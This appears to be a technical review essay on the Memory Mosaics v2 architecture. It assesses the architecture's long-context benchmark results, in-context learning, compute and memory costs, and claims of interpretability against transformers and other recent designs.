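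These are the scores after fine-tuning on long texts. They include results for two other transformers that Zhang and Bottou used to study the effect of more training data.

| Model | Training tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer | 200 billion | 37.0 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 22.1 |
| Small v2 | 200 billion | 44.3 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 36.9 |
| Large transformer | 200 billion | 48.6 | 42.9 | 40.7 | 33.8 |
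| Large transformer | 1 trillion | 51.2 | 48.8 | 44.7 | 41.1 |
| Large transformer, modified | 8 trillion | 59.2 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 46.9 |
| Large v2 | 1 trillion | 58.9 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 53.4 |

At 32,000 tokens, v2 leads a transformer trained on the same amount of data by 14.8 points at the small size and 12.3 at the large. RULER normally has 500 questions per task, which would give each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the random choice of questions can't explain gaps this large. The large v2 model still scored 46.4 at 64,000 tokens, twice the length of its fine-tuning texts.

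The designs scored almost the same on simpler retrieval. When the task was only to find one planted item in 32,000 tokens of text, the large transformer scored 99.6% and v2 scored 100%.

Zhang and Bottou also list scores for public models, of which Mistral 7B did best at 32,000 tokens, with 44.7. The public models had a small advantage because they could write 128 tokens per answer and v2 only 32, and a longer output is more likely to contain the right answer. But they all date from 2023 or early 2024, so beating them is no evidence that v2 would beat a transformer of similar size from 2026. Mistral's score shows that other transformers of that period could do somewhat better than the baseline's 41.1.

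### What long-context fine-tuning did to the transformer

Before the fine-tuning on long texts, the large models scored nearly the same at 4,000 tokens, with 59.3 for v2 and 57.7 for the transformer. Afterwards v2 scored 58.9, while the transformer fell to 51.2 at a length it had already handled well.

The final lead at 32,000 tokens therefore has three components:

| Component of v2's lead | Small models | Large models |
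| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead at 4K before fine-tuning | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Change in the 4K lead during fine-tuning | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Further change from 4K to 32K | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Lead at 32K | 14.8 | 12.3 |

For the large models, half of v2's lead over the transformer at 32,000 tokens appeared during fine-tuning, at a length that should not have required any new skill. If fine-tuning had affected the transformer's score as it did v2's, and the transformer had then declined with length as it actually did, the lead would be about 6 points instead of 12.

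The position encoding may be a cause. RoPE turns distance into an angle, and many of the angles that occur at 32,000 tokens do not occur when a model is trained on sequences of 4,096. Developers who extend a transformer's context usually slow the rotation first, then train until the model has adapted. Zhang and Bottou do not say whether or how they adjusted the encoding. A poor adjustment, or too little training after a good one, could reduce accuracy on short texts as well as long ones.

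Memory Mosaics avoid this fragility because they have no position encoding to adjust. This is a practical advantage over RoPE rather than over attention itself, since the full-attention layers of Kimi K3 already work without position encoding.

The small models are less open to this objection, because fine-tuning accounts for only 1.7 points of their gap. Before fine-tuning, the lead was about 13 points at the small size and 6 at the large one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the large models also had five times as much training data, but these results give no reason to expect the advantage to grow with scale.

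Researchers could build a better baseline with little compute by fine-tuning the existing large transformer with an established long-context recipe and confirming that its score at 4,000 tokens returns to about 57.7. Without that baseline, the comparison at 32,000 tokens does not isolate the effect of architecture.

### Eight times as much data

Zhang and Bottou also ask how much more data a transformer would need to match v2. Increasing the training data from 200 billion to 1 trillion tokens raised the large transformer's score at 32,000 tokens from 33.8 to 41.1, and training on 8 trillion raised it to 46.9. This transformer still scored 6.5 points below v2, although it took about seven times as much computation to train.

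At the most recent rate of improvement, about two points per doubling of the training data, the transformer would need around 80 trillion tokens to catch up. This extrapolation is very rough, since a better fine-tuning recipe might recover a similar number of points with almost no extra data. Zhang and Bottou point out that developers are running out of text, so they can't keep adding data for long.

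The 8-trillion-token transformer differs in more than the amount of training. Zhang and Bottou trained it on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, which should help with long contexts. It also uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. This saves computer memory but may reduce accuracy somewhat.

Even so, the comparison with the transformer provides the best evidence that v2 copes better with length. The two models are level at 4,000 tokens, but by 32,000 the transformer has lost 12.3 points and v2 has lost 5.5. A poor adjustment of RoPE could still explain part of the transformer's decline, but a general weakness at answering questions could not.

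### Learning to classify from examples

The second group of tests measures in-context learning directly. The model reads labelled examples and has to label a new one. Zhang and Bottou used three datasets:

- Banking77 sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories.
- TACRED labels the relation between two names in a sentence, with 41 possible relations.
- GoEmotions assigns one of 28 emotions to comments from Reddit.

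One "shot" contains one example of each category. Each test has a version with meaningful labels, such as "happy" or "angry", and a version with arbitrary labels, such as "class 1", where the model has to learn each category from its examples.

The large v2 model generally improved as the number of examples grew, while the transformer often stopped improving or got worse. On TACRED, the large v2 model led by 10.2 points with meaningful labels and 15.5 points with arbitrary ones. The small v2 model led by 16.7 and 12.7 points, respectively.

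On emotion classification at the large size, the advantage is at most about six points, so Zhang and Bottou's summary of more than 10% can't be true there if it means percentage points. Both models' plotted accuracies lie between about 26% and 31% with meaningful labels, and between about 6% and 11% with arbitrary labels. Guessing would give 3.6%, so neither model learned the task well with arbitrary labels.

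Other transformers also do worse with more examples, as the baseline does here. In results published by Tianle Li and colleagues in 2024, Mistral 7B fell from 53.3% on TACRED with one shot to 42.3% with five, and Qwen 1.5 7B fell from 47.3% with two shots to 40.6% with five. By the standards of early 2024, at least, the baseline's difficulty is therefore not due only to how Zhang and Bottou trained it.

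These tests are not fully independent of the question-answering tests. A TACRED example averages 77 tokens, so ten shots for each of its 41 classes come to about 32,000 tokens. Sixteen shots of Banking77 come to about 30,000. A transformer trained on 4,096 tokens can only have handled such inputs after the long-context fine-tuning, which damaged it. Its failure to benefit from more examples may therefore be partly the same failure to use long texts.

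Researchers could use shorter prompts to test whether v2's advantage in learning new tasks depends on the long-context stage. One shot of TACRED or several of GoEmotions fit within about 4,000 tokens, so researchers could run them on the models as they were before fine-tuning.

### More data and arbitrary labels

The 8-trillion-token transformer compares differently with v2 depending on the kind of label. With meaningful labels, the extra data let the transformer roughly match v2 overall. It must have been clearly ahead on emotions, because the plot that includes it extends to about 37%, higher than either v2 or the 1-trillion-token transformer reached.

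With arbitrary labels, the transformer trained on 8 trillion tokens remained far behind v2, and Zhang and Bottou report that the extra training made the transformer worse. They call this counterintuitive and do not explain it. More training might strengthen a model's reliance on what a label means, which is useless when the label is "class 1". Grouped-query attention might also be responsible, since the 8-trillion-token model is the only one that uses it. Training a transformer on 8 trillion tokens with separate keys for every head would show whether it is.

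This result fits the design better than the rest of the evidence does. A memory that pairs each example with the label after it can use an arbitrary label as easily as a meaningful one, because retrieval depends only on the similarity of the keys. The result also makes it unlikely that v2 leads only because it trains more efficiently, since eight times as much data should have offset that advantage.

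### The difference in size

The large v2 model has about 13% more parameters than the transformer, mainly because of its second contextual memory. At a context of 256 tokens, it also uses about 13% more computation per token (18.9 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 16.7 billion).

To show that this does not explain the results, Zhang and Bottou plot accuracy against parameter count and against computation, for question answering at 32,000 tokens and for TACRED with ten shots. At any budget, v2 is more than ten points ahead. But they trained only two sizes of each design, so the curves between about 1.5 and 9 billion parameters are interpolations.

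By a rough estimate, v2's larger size explains at most about two points of its lead over the transformer, much less than the fine-tuning might. The v2 score rises from 36.9 at about 1.5 billion parameters to 53.4 at 9.9 billion, or about 2 points per billion. At that rate, a v2 model with 8.8 billion parameters would score around 51, still 10 points above the transformer. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because part of the rise comes from the larger model's larger training set.

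### One step of fine-tuning

Models that had trained only on short texts differed sharply in how they handled long ones. Zhang and Bottou give no scores for the transformers beyond their training length, where RoPE stops working properly. Without any fine-tuning, v2 still answered some questions at eight times its training length:

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small v2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 34.1 | 31.7 |
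| Large v2 | 59.3 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 26.5 |

The large model lost 20 points between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and ended below the small one. The models can extrapolate, but only up to a limit, which the larger model reached sooner.

Very little fine-tuning repaired the damage. After one optimization step on long texts, the large v2 model's score at 32,000 tokens rose by 22 points, to about 48.5, and it reached its best performance after two steps. The transformer still scored lower after 800 steps than v2 did after one.

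The 22 points were a recovery from an unusually poor start. The small v2 model, which had no such collapse, gained only 5.2 points from its entire fine-tuning. A single step also used a lot of data, up to 34 million tokens if the batch size stayed at 1,024 texts.

Still, one fine-tuning step can hardly teach a model to answer questions about long texts. The large model probably had that ability already and failed only when its memories held far more pairs than in training. The bandwidth $\beta$ is a plausible cause. v2 computes it from the number of stored pairs, using a formula fitted during training to at most about 4,000 pairs. If the formula's exponent were off by 0.1, an eightfold increase in pairs would put $\beta$ off by about 23%. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning only the bandwidth parameters. If one step then recovered most of the 22 points, developers could extend v2's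 context with almost no extra training.

The practical advantage over the transformer seems real, but its size is uncertain because a transformer whose position encoding needs repair will take many steps to recover, and a better initial adjustment would shorten that recovery.

### Who has repeated the results

Zhang and Bottou presented v2 in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2025. Since then, no other group appears to have retrained it, and there is no sign of a larger run. The paper links to a code repository, but Bottou's page for the paper, last changed in March 2026, offers no trained weights. Without them, other researchers would have to pay for new training to fix the long-context baseline or test the arbitrary labels.

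Such a run is expensive but feasible. The large v2 model needs about $6\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 40,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor at 40% of its peak speed. The small one needs about a thirtieth of that.

The original authors may also have stopped working on Memory Mosaics. Bottou's list of papers, *Publications*, had no later work on them in April 2026, though it described that year's entries as still in progress. In February, writing as leonb in *More news* (2026), Bottou announced that he was moving from Meta to the Flatiron Institute, which studies computational methods for science. One reason he gave was that understanding AI matters more than just building it. That aim suits Memory Mosaics, but Meta supplied the support and hardware for the large runs.

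The first version of the design does have an independent test. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, retrained it at sizes below 1 billion parameters. On RegBench, the artificial languages that Zhang and colleagues had used, they varied the number of training examples:

| Training examples | Transformer accuracy | Memory Mosaic accuracy | Transformer distance | Memory Mosaic distance |
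| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 54.5% | 93.9% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 2,500 | 92.4% | 93.7% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 94.8% | 95.0% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 | 95.5% | 95.4% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A lower distance is better. The Memory Mosaic has a very large advantage with 1,000 examples and almost none with 2,500. This confirms that the architecture learns from less data, but it does not confirm the lasting lead over transformers that Zhang and colleagues reported. Scoring may partly explain why the two studies' results differ, since Santos and colleagues describe a single method for all the models, while the original comparison seems to have mixed two.

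The transformer's jump from 54.5% to 92.4% resembles the abrupt formation of induction heads. A Memory Mosaic has that mechanism from the start, but any transformer trained on a trillion tokens will have learned it long before training ends. The advantage that Santos and colleagues reproduced is therefore probably not the one that Memory Mosaics v2 shows at 10 billion parameters, and the 10-billion-parameter result still comes from only one group's experiments.

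### What long texts cost

Even if v2's lead holds up, its computing requirements for long texts would be similar to a transformer's. Zhang and Bottou say that efficiency was not their goal and that engineers could adapt the design to particular hardware. The large model's dimensions show how large the savings could be.

For each token, the 10-billion-parameter model's long-term memories store a key and a value, each of 4,096 numbers, in all 32 layers, or 262,144 numbers in total. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token and 17 gigabytes for a text of 32,768 tokens, almost as much as the roughly 20 gigabytes the model's weights take at the same precision. The short-term memories add only about 0.1 gigabytes.

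Computation also grows with the length of the text. By the last token of such a text, comparing the query with the stored keys and averaging the values takes about 17 billion operations, nearly as many as the rest of the model. A transformer with the same dimensions needs the same number of operations for this step, so v2 uses only about 7% more computation than the transformer at this length, compared with 13% more on short texts.

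Transformers have an easy way to reduce storage that v2 lacks. In grouped-query attention, four heads might share one set of keys and values, which cuts 17 gigabytes to about 4, while each head keeps its own queries. In a Memory Mosaic, the current key also serves as the query. Memory units that shared keys would therefore have identical queries, so they would match the same pairs and differ at most in bandwidth. The units could instead share values but keep separate keys, which would save less than half of the space.

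### Ways to reduce the cost

Zhang and Bottou propose two remedies, approximate hashing and hierarchical memory. *Publications* lists an example of the first, MagicPIG, which the two developed with other researchers for ordinary language models. MagicPIG uses locality-sensitive hashing to sample the stored pairs that are likely to matter. A hierarchical memory groups the pairs into blocks and compares the query with a summary of each block before searching inside the blocks that match best. With 512 blocks of 64 pairs, a search that opened 16 blocks would make 512 + 1,024 = 1,536 comparisons instead of 32,768.

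Both methods reduce the number of comparisons but don't solve the storage problem, because they still keep every pair. They can also miss a relevant pair if its hash or block summary is misleading. Zhang and Bottou have not reported results for v2 with either method.

Another approach is to change the kernel. The Gaussian kernel gives every stored pair some weight, however distant its key. Santos and colleagues replaced it with kernels that fall to exactly zero, such as

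$$K(k_i,q)=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\|k_i-q\|^2}{h^2}\Big)$$

where $h$ sets the distance beyond which a key no longer counts. In the earlier example, 999 poor matches pulled the Gaussian memory's answer down from nearly 10 to about 0.5. The squared distance from the query is 0.4 for the good match and 0.8 for the others, so setting $h^2=0.8$ removes all 999 poor matches and returns exactly 10.

The best of the new kernels adjust their cutoff to the scores, so that some pairs always remain. Models trained on up to 64 tokens were tested on recalling stored pairs from texts 16 times as long. A Memory Mosaic with a self-adjusting kernel got 86% right, compared with 68% for one that used a Gaussian over the 32 nearest keys. A transformer with ALiBi, whose penalty on distant tokens makes it poorly suited to this task, got 1%. On children's stories, the new kernels helped shallow networks but made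 almost no difference in networks with 12 layers.

Pairs with zero weight drop out of the average, which could also save computation. But the software still has to identify which keys are in range, and Santos and colleagues tested texts of at most a few thousand tokens, where they expected little speedup. The kernels may be more useful for improving v2's accuracy on long texts, where weak matches accumulate.

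*MemOnce* (2026) describes a different memory architecture, with a version compressed eightfold to reduce storage. At about 1 billion parameters, the compressed version beat a full-attention transformer on average over eight benchmarks, and the loss from compression shrank as the models grew. Moderate compression therefore looks promising, but these averages do not measure how well a model recalls an arbitrary detail from a long text. Heavily compressed memories do worst at this kind of recall, and it is where v2 has its clearest lead.

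Copying the hybrids may be the most practical option. If only every fourth layer of v2 kept a long-term memory and the rest kept only short-term ones, storage at 32,000 tokens would fall from 17 gigabytes to a little over 4. Transformer developers already make similar savings, and the change would be easy to implement because v2's memories are separate. Nobody seems to have tried it, so we don't know how much of its accuracy on long texts v2 would keep.

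## Whether these networks are easier to interpret

Memory Mosaics could be worth using even without an advantage in accuracy or cost, if people could understand them better than transformers. Zhang and colleagues say that people can, but understanding a network of memories can mean three different things:

- We know from the design what kind of thing a unit stores. For example, each pair in a contextual memory links the recent past to what came next.
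- We can find out after training what a given unit stores. For example, one unit might predict whether the next word is a person's name.
- We can use that knowledge to predict or change the model's behaviour. For example, removing the unit for names should make the model worse at names but leave its grammar intact.

For Memory Mosaics, there is strong evidence about the design, very little about what single units store, and mainly one coarse experiment on behaviour.

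### What the design reveals

We can learn more from the design of a contextual memory than from that of an attention head, because each unit has an explicit target and an explicit bandwidth. We can also learn something about a Hopfield network in advance, because its energy function determines where retrieval can end.

We know from the design, without running an experiment, what each unit does, but the description is the same for every unit. The larger v2 model has 1,024 long-term memories, 32 in each of its 32 layers. All of them link a summary of the past to a summary of what followed, so we can't learn from the design how they differ.

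### What single units store

The three-moons network is the only one for which Zhang and colleagues showed what trained units store. In its matrices, each moon had its own memory. For language, they plotted attention weights by position, which shows where a unit retrieves from on average but not what it retrieves, so a unit that tracks names could have the same plot as one that tracks verb tenses.

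Neither this paper nor the one on v2 reports what any single unit stores in a trained language model. In a simple first study, researchers could take each unit, collect the passages where its estimate of $v_T$ was most accurate, and look for a pattern, much as Geva and colleagues did with the keys of feed-forward layers.

### Removing the long-term memory

The one experiment on behaviour at full scale is a removal test. Zhang and Bottou took all the long-term memories out of the larger v2 model after training and repeated their evaluations:

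| Test | Complete model | Without long-term memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 13 common benchmarks | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| Average of 6 other common benchmarks | 42.1 | 34.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, one of the six | 47.8 | 24.6 |
| RULER questions at 4,000 tokens | 58.9 | 38.5 |
| RULER questions at 8,000 tokens | 55.5 | 22.2 |
| RULER questions at 32,000 tokens | 53.4 | 20.2 |

The removal cut 1.6 billion of the model's 9.9 billion parameters and lowered its average score over all 19 benchmarks from 52.2 to about 49.7. The loss on 13 of them was tiny, but it had to be, because Zhang and Bottou sorted the benchmarks by whether the removal hurt them.

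Short questions also make little use of the long-term memory. It is empty for the first 64 tokens, and the short-term memory holds every pair until the text exceeds 256 tokens. This may be why seven of the 13 scores stayed the same to one decimal place.

On RULER, the removal lowered scores greatly, as expected from the design, because a single short-term memory cannot reach an answer thousands of tokens back. The score at 4,000 tokens fell less than the others, perhaps because short-term memories in successive layers can pass information along, each reaching up to 255 tokens further back.

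The test therefore locates the recall of distant information in a component of the network. It removes all 1,024 memories at once, so it doesn't show what each one holds. The scores could fall just as far if no memory tracked anything recognizable. Researchers could also run a similar test on a transformer by masking its attention to distant tokens, so the result is not evidence that v2 is easier to interpret.

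### Deep layers and feed-forward layers

Single units will be harder to interpret in deep layers, where the values are learned vectors with no obvious meaning. Zhang and colleagues' best reply is that predictive disentanglement should work at every depth. If they are right, the values in deep layers would still represent separate parts of the prediction task. To interpret the units, people would also need to recognize those parts, and neither paper tests this.

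Another obstacle to interpreting v2 is that more than half of its parameters are in ordinary feed-forward layers. Zhang and Bottou reply that such a layer is a memory of key-value pairs. But the same is true of a transformer's feed-forward layers, and Ye and colleagues found no clear pattern in most of the pairs they sampled from those.

Zhang and Bottou could give the better reply that the architecture does not depend on this choice. They list explicit associative memories as one option for the layer, so a designer who cared more about transparency could switch back to them. Researchers would still have to work out what the stored values mean.

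### Whether retrieval weights explain outputs

Even when a memory gives most of its weight to one stored pair, that pair may not explain the output. Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied text classifiers with an attention layer and found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. They could also often find very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction.

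Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each example while keeping the rest of the model fixed. A trained model must compute its weights by one rule for all inputs, so it might be unable to produce those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by explanation.

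The dispute also applies to Memory Mosaics because they compute the same kind of weighted average. Suppose a memory holds the values $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 produce $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. In Memory Mosaics v2, values have 128 dimensions, so if a memory holds more than 129 key-value pairs, infinitely many sets of weights would produce the same output.

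A weight in a deep layer also doesn't correspond to a single word. By the tenth block, the vector at the 40th position combines information from many earlier tokens, so a large weight on that position doesn't single out the 40th token.

Neither paper on Memory Mosaics addresses this dispute, but the design supports a better answer than ordinary attention does. Each weight depends only on the similarity of the keys and a known bandwidth, so a large weight means the unit treats two moments as alike. An observer can check one step later whether doing so gave a good estimate. The weights and this check explain how the unit arrived at its output, but finding out whether that output influenced the next word requires an intervention.

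### Retrieving one pair at a time

Another way to avoid the dispute about weights is to stop averaging. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) turns each key and query into a string of 64 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A query retrieves the value most recently stored under exactly the same key, or zero if there is none. If there is a match, the output is a single stored value, so it is clear which pair it came from.

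Brösamle trained a network with two layers and one head per layer to read a list of token pairs and then name each token's partner. Its attention weights showed a clean two-layer induction head. An ordinary transformer learned the same mechanism but also put some weight on other tokens, which made the mechanism harder to trace.

The mechanism also implies that if a list pairs one token with several partners, the network should return the latest partner. It did, although it was never trained on such lists. The transformer and Gated DeltaNet, a compressed memory, spread their predictions over the partners. In this small network, then, researchers can read the memory's contents and use them to predict behaviour.

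Brösamle also trained language models with up to 834 million parameters but left their interpretation to future work. The models' memories would be convenient to study because each one is an ordinary dictionary. After 16,000 tokens, a dictionary in the largest model has about 1,700 entries on average, which means that many tokens must share a key. Researchers could check whether tokens that share a key have anything else in common.

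### Readable addresses

*HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) extends HiPPO, a method that summarizes a signal's past as the coefficients of a polynomial curve. Anyone with the coefficients can reconstruct the past as the network remembers it. The paper adds several mechanisms, including an associative memory whose keys are addresses between 0 and 1.

This memory also consists of curves, one for each component of the stored values. To store a value, the network computes an address and makes the smallest change to the curves' coefficients that makes each curve's height at that address equal the matching component of the value. To retrieve a value, it reads the heights at another address. This is the delta rule at full writing strength, but here a researcher can also plot where each value was stored.

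In a recall task, a network of about 25,000 parameters learned to write and read each association at a consistent address, and answered every question correctly. Transformers and other recurrent networks of similar size scored about 33%, roughly chance. This comparison is weak evidence about the architectures, because transformers need the right depth and position encoding for the task. On ordinary text, the network with readable memory did much worse than standard recurrent networks. Goffinet and colleagues suggest that continuous addresses suit language poorly.

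### Synapses for currencies and countries

The Dragon Hatchling, a language model from the company Pathway, provides more direct evidence of what a memory holds while a model reads real text. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, built it from a form of linear attention. Like a memory unit, it uses the same vector as key and query and retrieves only from earlier positions. Its keys have tens of thousands of components, none of them negative and most of them zero. Leaving out the effects of position, the memory is a matrix

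$$\sigma=\sum_{\tau} y_\tau\,x_\tau^{\top}$$

where $x_\tau$ is the key at time $\tau$ and $y_\tau$ is a similar vector from the layer below. An entry of $\sigma$ grows only when one particular component of $x$ and one of $y$ are active together. If a twentieth of the components were active at any time, independently of one another, this would happen about once in 400 tokens. An entry can therefore respond to something quite specific.

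Kosowski and colleagues call the entries synapses, after the connections between brain cells. In a model trained on European Parliament debates and their translations, they searched for synapses whose activity differed between sentences with and without a given concept. They found some that respond to names of currencies and others that respond to names of countries. A single synapse reacted to both "British Pound" in English and "livre sterling" in French.

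To check the currency synapse, the researchers generated 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. Across all pairs of one sentence from each group, the synapse had a higher value for the currency sentence about 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the synapse is associated with currencies, but the matrix has more than a hundred million entries, and the researchers describe only a few. The result is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that changing the synapse would change the translation.

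### Sparse transformers as a rival

Researchers can also make transformers easier to interpret without replacing attention. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

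They measured the benefit on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they froze as many parts of the network as possible at their average activity while keeping the loss at a target level, then counted the connections among the remaining parts. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall loss. Disabling only the parts in the circuit severely harmed performance, which confirmed that the model depended on them.

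One circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, as a memory with $\beta=0$ would, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes:

- A long nested list should get too few closing brackets, because the average falls as the text grows. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100.
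- A simple list should get too many if an unmatched bracket appears before it, for example in a comment.

The complete model made both mistakes. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also failed on long lists, so a circuit in a sparse model can reveal a weakness in a model that nobody has interpreted.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%.

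On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed the test, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary transformer. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and an ordinary model with the same architecture and training stories, the rates were 9.6% and 1.5%. Testing on new text was essential because 12% of Pythia's weights seemed to pass on the text used to write the rules.

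### What readability costs

These designs differ greatly in what researchers have managed to read and in how well they model language:

| Design | Network whose contents researchers have read | Performance as a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory Mosaics | 54 parameters, tracking three moons | Level with transformers on general benchmarks at about 10 billion parameters |
| Latest Exact Match Attention | Two layers with one head each | Larger models match transformers with 55% to 57% as many parameters |
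| HiPPO associative memory | One layer, about 25,000 parameters | Perplexity of 20.41 per character, against 5.54 for Mamba |
| Dragon Hatchling | Eight layers, about 38 million parameters | Similar to GPT-2-style transformers of equal size, up to 1 billion parameters |
| Weight-sparse transformers | At most tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same ability |

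Memory Mosaics v2 is by far the largest of these models and loses little or no performance. But the evidence that people can interpret individual components in a model of real text or code comes from the Dragon Hatchling and the sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse training to match the ability of the best models, so a memory network that was nearly as interpretable and needed much less compute would be valuable.

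### Tools made for transformers

The case for a new architecture also depends on whether existing interpretability tools would work on it. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tried three of them on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV:

- steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity to change its behaviour
- the tuned lens, which reads a provisional prediction from each layer
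- probes that recover the correct answer from a model fine-tuned to give a wrong one

Most of these methods worked on the recurrent models too. They need only the vectors that pass between layers, which recurrent models and transformers both have.

Tools that trace what happens inside a layer need more adaptation. *MambaLRP* (2024) adapts a method that passes the output score backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs. With rules tailored to Mamba, the method gave more faithful explanations than the others tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, lists questions about recurrent models that research on transformers has not addressed, including how a recurrent state stores and updates information and how to trace a cause through many updates.

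Interpretability tools should be easier to adapt to Memory Mosaics than to recurrent models, because Memory Mosaics keep a separate key-value pair for every token. Tools that follow attention from token to token should need only small changes. Researchers might also be able to reuse specific findings. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between the internal vectors of 110 pairs of models, using only unlabelled prompts. With these maps, they could transfer tools from one model to another, including the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. A natural extension would be to fit a map between a transformer and a Memory Mosaic.

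If the same tools work equally well on both architectures, any interpretability advantage of Memory Mosaics must come from something else. The obvious candidate is that each contextual unit has an explicit target.

### A fair test

Zhang and colleagues have published the code and stories for a suitable comparison of interpretability. Their 12-block Memory Mosaic and transformer are nearly the same size and have nearly the same loss on children's stories. The Memory Mosaic has 144 contextual units, and the transformer has 144 attention heads. Similar loss matters because a weaker model may be easier to explain only because it does less.

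Before any comparison, researchers should check that the explicit targets are a useful guide. For each unit, they could compute

$$R=1-\frac{\sum_T\|v_T-y_T\|^2}{\sum_T\|v_T-\bar v_T\|^2}$$

where $\bar v_T$ is the plain average of the values stored so far. If $R$ is close to 1, the unit predicts its target well. If $R$ is zero or negative, it does no better than a memory that ignores the query, and its target probably says little about its role. The calculation is cheap enough to run on every contextual unit in v2 as well.

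The comparison itself could have four parts:

1. A language model writes a rule for when each unit or head matters, without knowing which architecture it is describing. Researchers score the rules on new stories, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did.
2. The language model tries again for the Memory Mosaic, this time with information about each unit's target and the places where its estimates were accurate. The improvement measures how much the explicit target is worth.
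3. The language model predicts the effects of interventions before researchers carry them out. For example, after "a dog named Max", they could replace the value stored at "named" with the value that "Spot" would have produced. A unit that copies names should then make "Spot" more likely the next time the text reaches "named". Researchers would make the corresponding change in the transformer and compare how often the predictions were right.
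4. Researchers find the smallest set of units or heads that keeps the loss on simple tasks below a fixed level, as Gao and colleagues did for sparse transformers.

They should repeat all of this with several training runs, since two networks with the same architecture can divide up the work differently.

If the Memory Mosaic did better only when the language model knew the targets, Zhang and colleagues would be right about where its transparency comes from. If it did no better even then, knowing what kind of thing a unit stores would not help much in understanding a trained network. A clear advantage would justify repeating the test on v2, once with its current feed-forward layers and once with explicit persistent memories replacing them.
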